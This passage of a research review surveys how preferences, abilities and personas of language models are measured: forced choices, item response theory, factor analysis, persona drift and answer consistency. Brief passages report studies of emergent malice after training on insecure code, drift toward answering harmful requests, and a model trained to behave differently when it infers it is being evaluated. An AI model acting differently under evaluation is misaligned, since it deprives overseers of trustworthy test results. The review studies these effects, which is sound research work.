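Trhlik and colleagues also report that the exchange rate for a typical pair was 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another. That figure calls for more caution because they defined an exchange rate as the ratio of two utilities, not of two quantities, and this ratio is unstable when the lower utility is close to zero. Comparing the highest and lowest of five estimates would also produce a gap from noise alone.

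If forced choices measure a preference, other ways of asking should give a similar ranking. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) tested this with 15 outcomes that affect an AI, such as shutdown and loss of memory. Eight models responded in five formats, one of which used Mazeika's prompt word for word. In two other formats, the model collected points that came with an increasingly severe outcome, and Hung recorded when it stopped collecting them.

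The forced-choice ranking correlated 0.99 with the models' predictions of their own forced choices. Its correlations with the two points tasks were 0.01 and -0.29, neither distinguishable from zero with only 15 outcomes. Hung also isolated how each model's ranking differed from those of other models. About 88% of this variation changed with the format, whereas simulated data with no effect of format seldom gave more than 37%.

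Hung did the study in a short research sprint. The second figure covers only the five models that gave enough usable answers, which excludes Claude. Hung acknowledges that the negative correlation might also reflect a scoring error in one of the points tasks. Models differed in their preferences about human oversight in much the same way in every format, but for most other outcomes, their forced choices give little indication of how they would answer if asked differently.

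### Do fitted preferences predict action?

Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This test requires more than picking a letter, but the answers are still statements about hypothetical cases.

Wang and colleagues required models to pick one of two tasks in the first line of their reply and then start on it. They fitted a Bradley-Terry scale to the choices, with a term for position bias. Models strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. When given complete freedom, models usually write abstract reflections, and they nearly always preferred questions based on this writing to questions that people had asked. The most and least favoured types of question were typically more than 600 points apart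 on the Elo scale used in chess. At a gap of 600 points, a model should choose the favoured type about 97% of the time.

In another experiment, models chose between doing a task with a given number of items and doing it with twice as many. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. This held even when the amount of text was the same, so a general preference for short answers can't explain the difference.

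These are preferences about real tasks, and they are the best evidence that fitted scales can describe something models do. Wang and colleagues compare the design to economics experiments in which people have a reason to choose truthfully because they get what they choose. That works for people because they care what they get, but it is unclear whether a model cares which task it does. The study didn't test whether utilities from hypothetical choices predict these real ones.

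*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to that test. It fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then used them to predict the results of economic games. The comparison covered only the final round of each game, when no later round could influence a decision. Predictions and results differed most consistently in how much money the model obtained for itself. For the partner's money and the environment, the difference varied with the game and the model.

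In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first used Mazeika's method to fit utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were either policies or numbers of people or animals saved. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

Each model then entered imaginary competitions in which it wrote an essay, a grant abstract or a report on a technical failure, or translated a Chinese text. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. AI judges compared the two pieces without seeing what was at stake. The researchers also ran three comparisons that didn't depend on the model's utilities:

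| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make an effort or no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. Neither a larger gap in utility nor letting the models reason before writing an essay made a difference. This result is much more informative than an ordinary failure to find an effect, because the judges could detect better work and the models had room to improve. The effort instruction raised quality well above the level they reached for a high-ranked outcome.

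Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted utilities aren't desires of the kind that motivate animals. This is well supported for the quality of writing, but the utilities may still influence other behavior. A conscientious translator does equally good work for a client they admire and one they don't, but may still choose one over the other. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional, though they didn't ignore the stakes altogether, since the harmful outcomes lowered the quality of their work.

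Zhou and Ackerman cite research by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A developer worried about a model's ranking of countries would therefore learn more from testing its advice on where to send aid than from checking whether it writes worse essays for a country it ranks low.

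## Ability scales built from the answers of many models

Scaling can also rank models by ability. Developers usually report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. This percentage depends on the questions as well as the model, so 80% on an easy benchmark may take less ability than 40% on a hard one. Designers of school and admissions tests have the same problem, and they deal with it by estimating the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker together, from one large table of right and wrong answers.

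### Item response theory

Item response theory gives each question, or item, a curve that relates ability to the chance of a correct answer. In the common two-parameter version, the chance is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty, and $a$ is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the curve rises. If the discrimination is 1.5, the difficulty 0 and the ability 1, the chance is $1/(1 + e^{-1.5})$, or about 82%. The table compares this item with two others:

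| Item | Ability -1 | Ability 0 | Ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination 1.5, difficulty 0 | 18% | 50% | 82% |
| Discrimination 0.5, difficulty 0 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| Discrimination 1.5, difficulty 1 | 5% | 18% | 50% |

When every item has a discrimination of 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model, with each answer treated as a match between a language model and a question. Multiple-choice tests often need a third parameter to account for guessing, because a language model that picks answers at random gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

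Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so software searches for the values that make the whole table of answers most probable. It usually assumes that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the average of the models in the table, and the same model would get a lower number if the other models were stronger.

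Two models that each get 60% right, one on easy items and the other on hard ones, now receive different abilities. Researchers can also predict whether a model will answer an item it hasn't seen, as long as enough other models have answered it. And they can work out which items are worth asking, because an item reveals most about a model that has an even chance of getting it right. Its information is

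$$I(\theta) = a^2\,P\,(1 - P)$$

and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Fifty items with a discrimination of 1.5 whose difficulty equals the model's ability give a standard error of 0.19. If the same items are three units too easy, the standard error is 0.90, and the test says almost nothing about how good the model is.

### Shorter and adaptive tests

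Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, used item information to cut six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning from 28,632 questions to 858. Working from the answers of more than 5,000 models on a public leaderboard, they dropped questions that nearly every model got right or that were unrelated to the total score, then used random sampling to reduce each benchmark to 350. They then fitted the curves, divided the range of ability into bands, and kept the most informative question in each band. For models left out of the fitting, the 858 answers predicted the average score on the six full benchmarks with a typical error of 0.58 percentage points.

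Much of that saving comes from redundancy in the benchmarks. The best of 10,000 random selections of the same size had an error of 0.80 points, so someone who only wants a score from fewer questions could do nearly as well without item response theory.

An adaptive test picks different questions for each model. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure for medical questions. The software starts with a random question and updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer. It then selects the unused question that is most informative at the current estimate, and stops after a set number, such as 50 or 100. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) used the length of each model's written reasoning as well as the correctness of its answers, and reached accurate estimates with fewer questions than correctness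 alone required.

"Accurate" here means close to the estimate from the full set of questions, so an accurate short test reproduces the result of the long one, whatever the long one measures. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of these methods, notes that an adaptively chosen set may no longer represent the whole benchmark, and that some methods need well-calibrated data from earlier models. Such data go out of date quickly, because a question that was hard for every model in 2024 may be easy for one that reasons before answering.

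### What benchmarks measure

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of all the articles had a widely accepted definition. Of the 445 articles, 53.4% gave some evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

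These figures depend on the reviewers' judgment, and pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance). The reviewers also accepted fairly modest evidence of validity, such as the use of realistic coding tasks. A benchmark can go wrong even when its topic is clear. In one of the reviewers' examples, exams that students take without a calculator use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers.

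Most questions also need several abilities at once. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, argue that benchmark scores hide this mixture and so often overstate what models can do. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, tried to separate the abilities with 18 rubrics. Each rubric rates how much a question demands in one respect, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, on a scale from 0 to 5 or above. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

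GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with a consensus of five people (0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good). Zhou and colleagues called a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its questions' demand for that ability had an average of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. By this standard, 15 of the 20 benchmarks were not sensitive to any ability their designers had named. MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, was sensitive only to attention and scanning, because the model has to find the relevant details in a patient's notes.

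The researchers chose the thresholds themselves, and the requirement for spread is strict. A benchmark made up entirely of hard logic problems would fail it, even though it would test logic. The ratings are more convincing as an explanation of why scores differ. One small DeepSeek model got 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Both supposedly test mathematical reasoning, but a typical GSM8K question had a demand of 2 for quantitative reasoning and 1 for logic, while the olympiad problems were around 4 or 5.

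### Predicting success from a question's demands

Because the rubrics fix the difficulty of each question, Zhou and colleagues could estimate a model's ability without comparing it with other models. For knowledge of natural science, they took the questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand for that knowledge, plotted the model's success rate at each level, and fitted a curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. It was 4.3 for Llama 3.1 405B, which answered 62% of these questions correctly. In the 2025 preprint of the study, they point out that repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would lower the percentage to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

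The estimates are less certain at the top of the scale. There were few questions at level 5, and the best of the 15 models, such as OpenAI's o1, answered some of them correctly. The researchers assumed that success falls to zero at level 20 and gave this assumption half the total weight when fitting the curves. Ability estimates above 5 therefore depend partly on this assumption, and measuring newer models would require harder questions.

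For each model, the researchers also trained a classifier to predict from the ratings which questions the model would get right. The average AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5, was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of training, and 0.75 for entire benchmarks left out. A Llama model trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks (0.84) but worse on new ones (0.79), and its performance fell much further on new benchmarks. Predicting from a model's average score alone is no better than guessing, because that score is the same for every question.

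Standard item response theory can't make these predictions, because it needs other models' answers to estimate a new question's difficulty. The ratings are available as soon as someone writes the question, which is why *Scales++* (2025) also uses them to choose short test sets.

This is good evidence that the ratings capture what makes questions hard for models, but weaker evidence that a model has 18 separate abilities. The classifiers learned from each model's right and wrong answers without using its ability profile, and Zhou and colleagues found that six of the dimensions predicted success about as well as all 18.

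### The general factor

Instead of choosing the abilities beforehand, researchers can infer them from the pattern of scores. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general intelligence behind them all. Factor analysis makes the idea precise. With a single factor, the score of test-taker $i$ on test $j$ (measured in standard deviations from the mean) is

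$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}$$

where $g_i$ is the test-taker's position on the factor, $\lambda_j$ is the test's loading, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever is specific to that test. Two tests should then correlate at the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. The software looks for loadings that reproduce the whole table of correlations, and adds factors if one isn't enough. The average squared loading is the share of the variation that the factor explains.

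A general factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation in test scores among people, and studies of language models have found higher figures. It explained 66% of the variation among 591 models in a study by Ilić and Gignac, described in Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). It explained 75% among 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and 79% in Kipnis and colleagues' data.

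A strong general factor can appear without a general ability. If two otherwise unrelated skills both improve with each generation of models, and each correlates 0.9 with the release date, they will correlate 0.81 with each other, just as if one ability produced both. Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for size, since larger models do better at almost everything and people have no comparable design setting. A statistical model in which size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores, fitted the leaderboard data better than ordinary factor analysis and had no such dominant factor. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the number of parameters accounted for only 25% of the variation in the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's data.

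### Clones and changing populations

Both item response theory and factor analysis normally treat test-takers as independent. Many models on a leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, which Kipnis and colleagues compare to testing batches of clones. If $n$ models come in families of $m$, and members of a family correlate at $\rho$, they are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

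independent models for estimating an average. With 5,000 models in families of 50 and a correlation of 0.8 (invented figures), this comes to about 124. A gap in one base model's knowledge can then make a question look hard simply because its many descendants all miss it.

As a check, Kipnis and colleagues kept only the latest model from each leaderboard user, and the distribution of scores hardly changed. This is only partly reassuring, because different users may have started from the same base model. A stronger check is to leave out a whole model family, fit the scale to the rest, and see whether it predicts the missing family's answers.

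The models are also not a sample from a stable population. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and each year's models replace the last. In a blog post, the ADeLe Team, which developed the 18 scales, points out that three studies using different models and benchmarks found three, one and two factors respectively. The team makes the same objection to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a well-known ranking based on item response theory, because its scale shifts as new models and benchmarks are added. The team is promoting an alternative, but the objection follows from how the method works.

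Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the first principal component of scores on four benchmarks explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived late in 2024. The later figure comes from just four models. Random scores for four models on four tests would put about 60% of the variation on the first component, so the apparent split into separate abilities could be noise. Krakauer calls the results descriptive and says they need more data.

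Models may also have seen the questions during training. If only some models have, an item's curve reflects exposure as well as ability. Short public tests are especially easy to learn. When Kipnis and colleagues trained three small Llama models on one version of their test, scores on that version rose by 6 to 8 points, while scores on a second version with different questions rose by no more than about 3.

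### Cognitive tasks compared with human data

Psychologists group mental tasks by the abilities they are thought to need, such as working memory or social reasoning. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these groups also apply to language models. They gave text versions of 13 tasks, in five groups, to 54 open-weight models from 23 families. In one working memory task, the 2-back, the subject reads a series of letters and says whether each matches the letter two places earlier.

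The first principal component explained 39% of the variation and correlated 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. After the researchers removed the effect of size, the first component still explained 27%, so size does not account for everything the models' scores have in common.

If digit span and the 2-back both depend on working memory, a model's score on one should help predict its score on the other, beyond what its general level predicts. Hou and colleagues left out one family at a time and predicted its scores, first from the general component alone and then with scores from the same group of tasks added. Adding those scores reduced the error by 3%, with a confidence interval from about -6% to 6%. They also tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and 14.6% did at least as well as the psychologists' grouping.

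This result is probably not due to a test too weak to detect real groups. In simulated data with groups as distinct as people's, the correct grouping was among the best 5% in 97 of 100 runs. The comparison with actual people is less clear. Among 345 people who had done five of the tasks, correlations were 0.16 higher within groups than between them, while for models they were 0.02 lower. The confidence interval for the difference between people and models runs from -0.10 to 0.37, so their structures could be the same.

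The tasks may also measure something different in models than in people. The earlier letters in the 2-back stay in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to remember them. Models still reported a match for 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. In another task, models and people had to name a colour label while ignoring a conflicting colour word. The conflict cut models' accuracy from 93% to 56%, and people's only from 98% to 93%. Both groups show the interference effect, but the large difference is a reason to doubt that the same process causes it. The gap was much smaller in models with 27 billion parameters or more.

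Response bias affected one of the tests of self-knowledge. Models classified strings of letters and bet one or two sweets on each answer, and 37 of the 54 always bet the same amount. Gemma 3 27B was right 87% of the time but always made the low bet. When the researchers labelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models nearly always chose the same letter, whichever amount it stood for.

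### Differences between models and the structure of one model

Even a perfectly measured factor describes differences between models, and it may not correspond to anything inside a single model. For example, newer phones tend to have both better cameras and faster processors, so a factor analysis of phones from the past 15 years would produce a strong general factor, even though no phone contains a part that makes both its camera and its processor good.

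Psychologists have argued about what the general factor is since Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that tests correlate because each draws on an overlapping sample of many small processes. Krakauer distinguishes the general factor as a statistical summary, which few people dispute, from the claim that a single capacity causes the scores. The high percentages for language models support only the summary, because they would look much the same whether models had one general mechanism or hundreds of separate ones that all improve with more training.

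Factor analysis can also miss an ability that every model has, just as a comparison of personality scores can miss a trait that every model shares. Nearly all current models write grammatical English, for example, so a study of their scores would be unlikely to find a grammar factor. The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis misses abilities that every model lacks, too.

A general score can still help someone choose between two models. But to find out whether mathematics and programming depend on the same mechanism in Llama, a researcher would have to change Llama, for instance by switching off some components, and test whether it gets worse at both.

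## Is there one stable subject to measure?

Researchers who alter Llama to see what changes are treating Llama as one thing. They do the same whenever they attach a model's name to a questionnaire score, concept map or ability scale. Psychologists can usually assume that a person is a single subject, because a person has one body and one memory. A language model has one set of weights, but thousands of conversations may use them at the same moment, under different instructions and with no shared memory.

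### A model can play many characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) presents an influential version of this objection. If a base model's prompt opens with a description of a polite, helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would write, so the model plays that character. A different opening produces a different character, and a user can change the character during the conversation. The training text contains a huge range of characters, including rejected lovers and rogue AIs. On this view, a questionnaire measures whichever character the prompt has produced, and the base model has no authentic voice of its own.

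A model may not even settle on one character. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to think of an object for a game of 20 questions. A person would pick an object and stick to it. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the model doesn't pick one and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers, but if the player regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that also fits. A single game can't reveal this, because someone who had chosen an object at the start would give equally consistent answers.

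The redraw only works at an ordinary sampling temperature. Near zero, the software would nearly always draw the same object, whether or not the model had chosen one earlier. Shanahan and colleagues also concede that a model could commit to an object by recording it where the user can't see it. Models that reason privately before answering can now do this.

Their paper is about base models, but most studies of traits and preferences test instruction-tuned models. The objection applies to those models only if instruction tuning leaves the assistant as one character among many.

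### The default assistant as something to measure

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) accept that models simulate characters but argue that the extra training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how a chatbot behaves. Researchers can study those traits without assuming that the model itself has them, just as readers can discuss the motives of a character in a novel.

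Their evidence includes the finding that models trained to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests also start to express a desire to harm people. This suggests a change of character rather than just a habit of writing bad code, since someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the models don't start to express this desire, presumably because writing such code on request is no sign of malice. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the character explains.

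In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in the hidden states of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as analyst, bard and ghost, and averaged the hidden states of its replies. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 principal components captured 70% of the variation between roles. The first component ran from fantastical characters to roles like reviewer and consultant, and was nearly the same in all three models (correlations above 0.92). The default assistant lay almost at one end. Part of this pattern may reflect how fully a model took on each role, because the analysis included replies in which the model still called itself an AI.

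Lu and colleagues then measured how far each model moved from its default during conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. All three models stayed close to the default when they helped with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in how far the next reply was from the default. The further a reply was from the default, the more likely the model was to answer a harmful request on the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52).

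The default assistant is therefore something real that researchers can measure in these models, though the models are only loosely tied to it. Some of the messages that moved them furthest from it pressed them to reflect on their own workings or describe their experiences. A personality item is much milder, but a long interview about a model's inner life may change the character the researcher wants to describe.

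The role-play view also affects how to interpret evidence from inside models. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in the hidden states that tracks how much a model likes a task. For the default assistant persona, the reading along this direction was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an evil persona, the reading for phishing was high. A probe that predicts a model's choices may therefore detect the preferences of the current character rather than preferences that belong to the weights.

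Some roles change a model more than others do. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study in which models convincingly imitated historical figures while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact. The training that makes a model broadly malicious changed those representations much more. This suggests that telling a model to play Charles Darwin alters less of it than a lasting change to the assistant does.

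Behaviour also offers some evidence of stable differences between models. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), five of six models kept the same order, from cautious to risk-taking, across three tasks. If the rankings were random, the chance that any five of the six would match like this would be no more than about 1 in 2,400. The sixth model, Grok 4, was the most risk-taking on one task and the most cautious on the other two. A researcher who used only one task could therefore have ranked the other five correctly but placed Grok 4 at the wrong extreme.

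### Repeating and rewording a question

Even with the character fixed, a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks came in 136 families of four. Tasks within a family differed in details such as names or layout but tested the same skill at the same difficulty. Each of 18 models attempted every task six times.

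If $c$ of $n$ attempts are right, the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from them are all right is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If a model gets a task right in five of six attempts, one attempt picked at random from the six has an 83% chance of being right, but four picked at random have only a 33% chance of all being right. Multiplying the four-attempt figures for the four tasks in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

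The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right on all 16 attempts, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% on a single try to 63.0% on all 16.

Much of that drop is expected because small error rates compound. The five best models averaged 96.9% on a single try, so if their errors had been independent, they would have got all 16 right about 60% of the time ($0.969^{16}$). They did much better because their errors were concentrated on a few tasks. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed on all six attempts, and half from tasks that it sometimes got right.

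Within a family, failing one task only weakly predicted failing the other three. In most families where one of the 12 best models failed at all, it had trouble with only one task and got the others right on every attempt. A model that miscounts the mugs in one picture may count correctly in the next, so a single item can't show that a model has or lacks a skill.

These figures don't estimate how often models make mistakes in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it. They also dropped tasks that two or more of four people had failed, but even on the remaining original tasks, individual people were right only 90.8% of the time. None of the people repeated a task, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

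Other studies suggest that human consistency depends on what researchers measure. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people who saw reasoning problems again after getting them wrong were only moderately consistent. Personality scores were steadier in *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), which reworded the items of a Big Five inventory and found a consistency of 0.88 to 0.93 between the two versions among educated young adults.

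Models can also be more consistent than people. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people gave the same answer to paraphrased questions about values roughly 85% of the time. The rate was about 90% for one model and 100% for eight others. Reversing the order of the options on a question about attention to politics changed the share of respondents choosing one answer by 4.4 percentage points among people and 10.6 among Mistral's simulated respondents. For the other models tested, the change was half a point or less. A model that gives the same answers to paraphrased questions may still be affected by the order of the options, so researchers have to test each kind of change separately.

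### Which variations matter most

Researchers often respond to this variability by repeating the same prompt many times. That gives a precise answer about one prompt. If $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between wordings and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance between repeats, the error variance of an average over $n_w$ wordings with $n_r$ repeats each is

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n_w n_r}$$

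Suppose the variance between wordings and the variance between repeated answers to the same wording are both 1. Asking one wording 20 times leaves an error variance of 1.05, while asking 20 wordings once each leaves 0.10. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which going from 1 repeat to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the differences between wordings, and it may not remove all the variation between repeats. In one test they describe, a large open-weight model still gave 80 different replies in 1,000 runs at that setting.

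Varying the writing task may matter more than varying the wording. Trhlik and colleagues also asked their five models which of two countries had, for example, cooler people or a more interesting culture. They again posed the question both alone and within the same four writing tasks, such as a news article or a Reddit post. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the writing task significantly altered the choices in 37% of comparisons. Paraphrasing did so in 10%, and changing the temperature did so in 5%, about the rate expected by chance at the usual significance threshold.

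The bare question was itself a context that affected the answers. All five models leaned further towards the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) when they answered it than they did on average across the settings. A study that paraphrases a bare question a hundred times could therefore find a preference that is very stable across the paraphrases but changes when the model is given a writing task.

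The same problem arises with models that work as agents. *Read and Ignore* (2026) compared ten models in an empty test environment and in four public service scenarios. The ranking by how often they produced any work carried over well (0.79), but the ranking by how often they read the available records hardly did (0.19). Evidence that one behaviour is stable is therefore weak support for the claim that another is.

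### Tests that models have already read

The training text of a language model may contain the questionnaire, its scoring key and articles about how people answer it. The most direct check is whether the model can recite the items. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, ran this check on 37 models that had answered work questionnaires in the role of Lithuanian employees. Verbatim recall was at most 4.7% and was unrelated to how closely a model's answers resembled those of real employees.

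That makes simple copying an unlikely explanation, but a model could have learned which answers go together without being able to reproduce an item. The items are also harder to recall in Lithuanian, because the instruments are better known in other languages.

Items that appeared after a model's training avoid the problem for a while. *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) repeated a mathematics test with an exam that went online only in May 2024, too late for the answers to be in the model's training text. But a published exam can be used to train later models. Kelly and colleagues therefore released only 112 of their 544 tasks. Keeping the rest private protects them, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes.

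Researchers can also change a detail in a familiar item, as Marjieh and colleagues did when they shifted musical notes away from their standard frequencies. A model that has learned the answer but not the method may still answer the original question. In about 8% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model either gave the original solution to a well-known puzzle whose key condition had changed or accepted a false premise.

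New or reworded items help most when there is a right answer to work out. They help less with a personality test, because a model can give the answer a conscientious person would give even if it hasn't seen that particular item.

### Formats that hide knowledge or supply a shortcut

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Chaz Firestone (2020) argued that a machine's failure shows a lack of competence only if the test was fair to the machine, and that the same holds for people. His own earlier work provides an example. Image-recognition programs that had to pick from a fixed list of labels sometimes confidently labeled patterns that look like noise to people. This seems to show that the programs see nothing the way people do, but when people had to choose from such labels too, they often guessed the one the program had picked. Firestone recommended giving machines human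 limits, giving people machine limits, or fitting the task to each.

Kelly and colleagues partly followed the second of these. The models had no tools, and people could not use calculators, web searches or copy-and-paste. People still did worst on mathematical and verbal reasoning tasks and best on visual ones, while the models showed the reverse. Human and model accuracy correlated at -0.64 across 19 task types.

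A person who solves hard logic puzzles can almost certainly count the objects in a photograph, so an examiner can infer something about counting from the puzzle score. The same inference fails for a model. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), an article from the University of Sydney, calls it "fundamentally misleading" to benchmark AI with tests of human ability. That is too strong if researchers use the score only to describe performance on similar questions, but it is a fair warning about everything else people usually infer from it.

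Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank (2024) applied an idea from child psychology in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. A young child may understand a story but fail a test on it because the question is confusing. Hu and Frank tested the same abilities in more and less demanding formats. On reasoning tasks, the harder format required a model to produce the answer, while the easier one only required it to favour the answer among given options. For grammar and word prediction, the harder format asked the model directly, and the easier one used the probabilities it assigned to text. Models scored lower in the harder formats, and the gap was largest for small models and those with less training data. An ability that seems to appear at a certain size may therefore have been present in smaller models that couldn't handle the format.

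The easiest format is not necessarily the most accurate. A model that can rule out two of four options and guesses between the other two will average 50% without knowing any of the answers. Pasternak's larger models also did better when asked to choose between sentences than when scored by string probabilities, so a format that helps one model may lower another's score.

The amount of reasoning a model is allowed before it answers is also a task demand. Gemini 3.6 Flash completed whole families on Humanity's First Exam 8.0% of the time with no reasoning and 44.7% at its high setting. Moving from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's completion rate from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Each score measures a model at one reasoning setting rather than its ability in general, much as a person's score can depend on whether they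 had scrap paper.

### Noticing the test

A model could change its behaviour if it recognised a test. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Hua and colleagues that shows this is possible. The researchers trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that it adds type hints (labels for the kind of data a program uses) only when someone is evaluating it. The model then added type hints when the prompt said it was being evaluated, or when it could infer this. But the researchers planted the rule, so the result doesn't show how often models develop such rules in ordinary training.

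A questionnaire is easy to recognise, so a model may give flattering answers. A bare choice between two countries is also unlike most of what users write. Researchers can hide the same decision inside a realistic task and see whether the answer changes.

But a change wouldn't prove that the model had detected the test. In Trhlik's study of preferences between outcomes, the Reddit post shifted the rankings most, followed by the bare question. A Reddit post looks less like a test than a bare question, so context can change answers greatly without the model detecting a test. Researchers need to compare the test-like setting with several realistic ones to see whether it differs from all of them in the same direction.

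### Adapt human tests, validate them or build new ones?

Adapting a human test takes little work and lets researchers compare models with people. They can balance positively and negatively keyed items, vary the order of options, and rewrite items that assume the test-taker has a body. These changes remove known errors, but they can't show that the test measures the same thing in a model as in a person.

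Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė show that plausible answers can be far from valid. On their measure of similarity to real survey data, the best of the 37 models scored 0.81. A statistical formula fitted to other employees, with no language model involved, scored 0.82, and the employees' own answers scored 0.89. The models usually got the direction of relationships right, but a prediction formula trained on their answers and applied to real people did worse than predicting the average for everyone ($R^2 = -0.14$, compared with 0.28 for a formula trained on people's answers). These results count mainly against using models as substitutes for people, which demands more of them than a test of their own traits would.

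That last comparison used an outside criterion, a result that the test didn't produce. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, describes a dispute about whether such criteria are enough. Some researchers accept a model as a stand-in for people if its results match human results, while others also want evidence that it reaches those results by a similar process. Accurate prediction is enough for a company that only needs to know how a model will treat customers, but a psychologist who wants to explain human behaviour has reason to want evidence about the process too.

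Comparing test results with outside criteria has revealed failures that reliability statistics did not, as in the comparisons of self-reports with behaviour. Didenko and colleagues mention another case, in which 14 models completed both a values questionnaire and free-text descriptions of situations. The typical correlation between a model's value rankings on the two was only 0.04.

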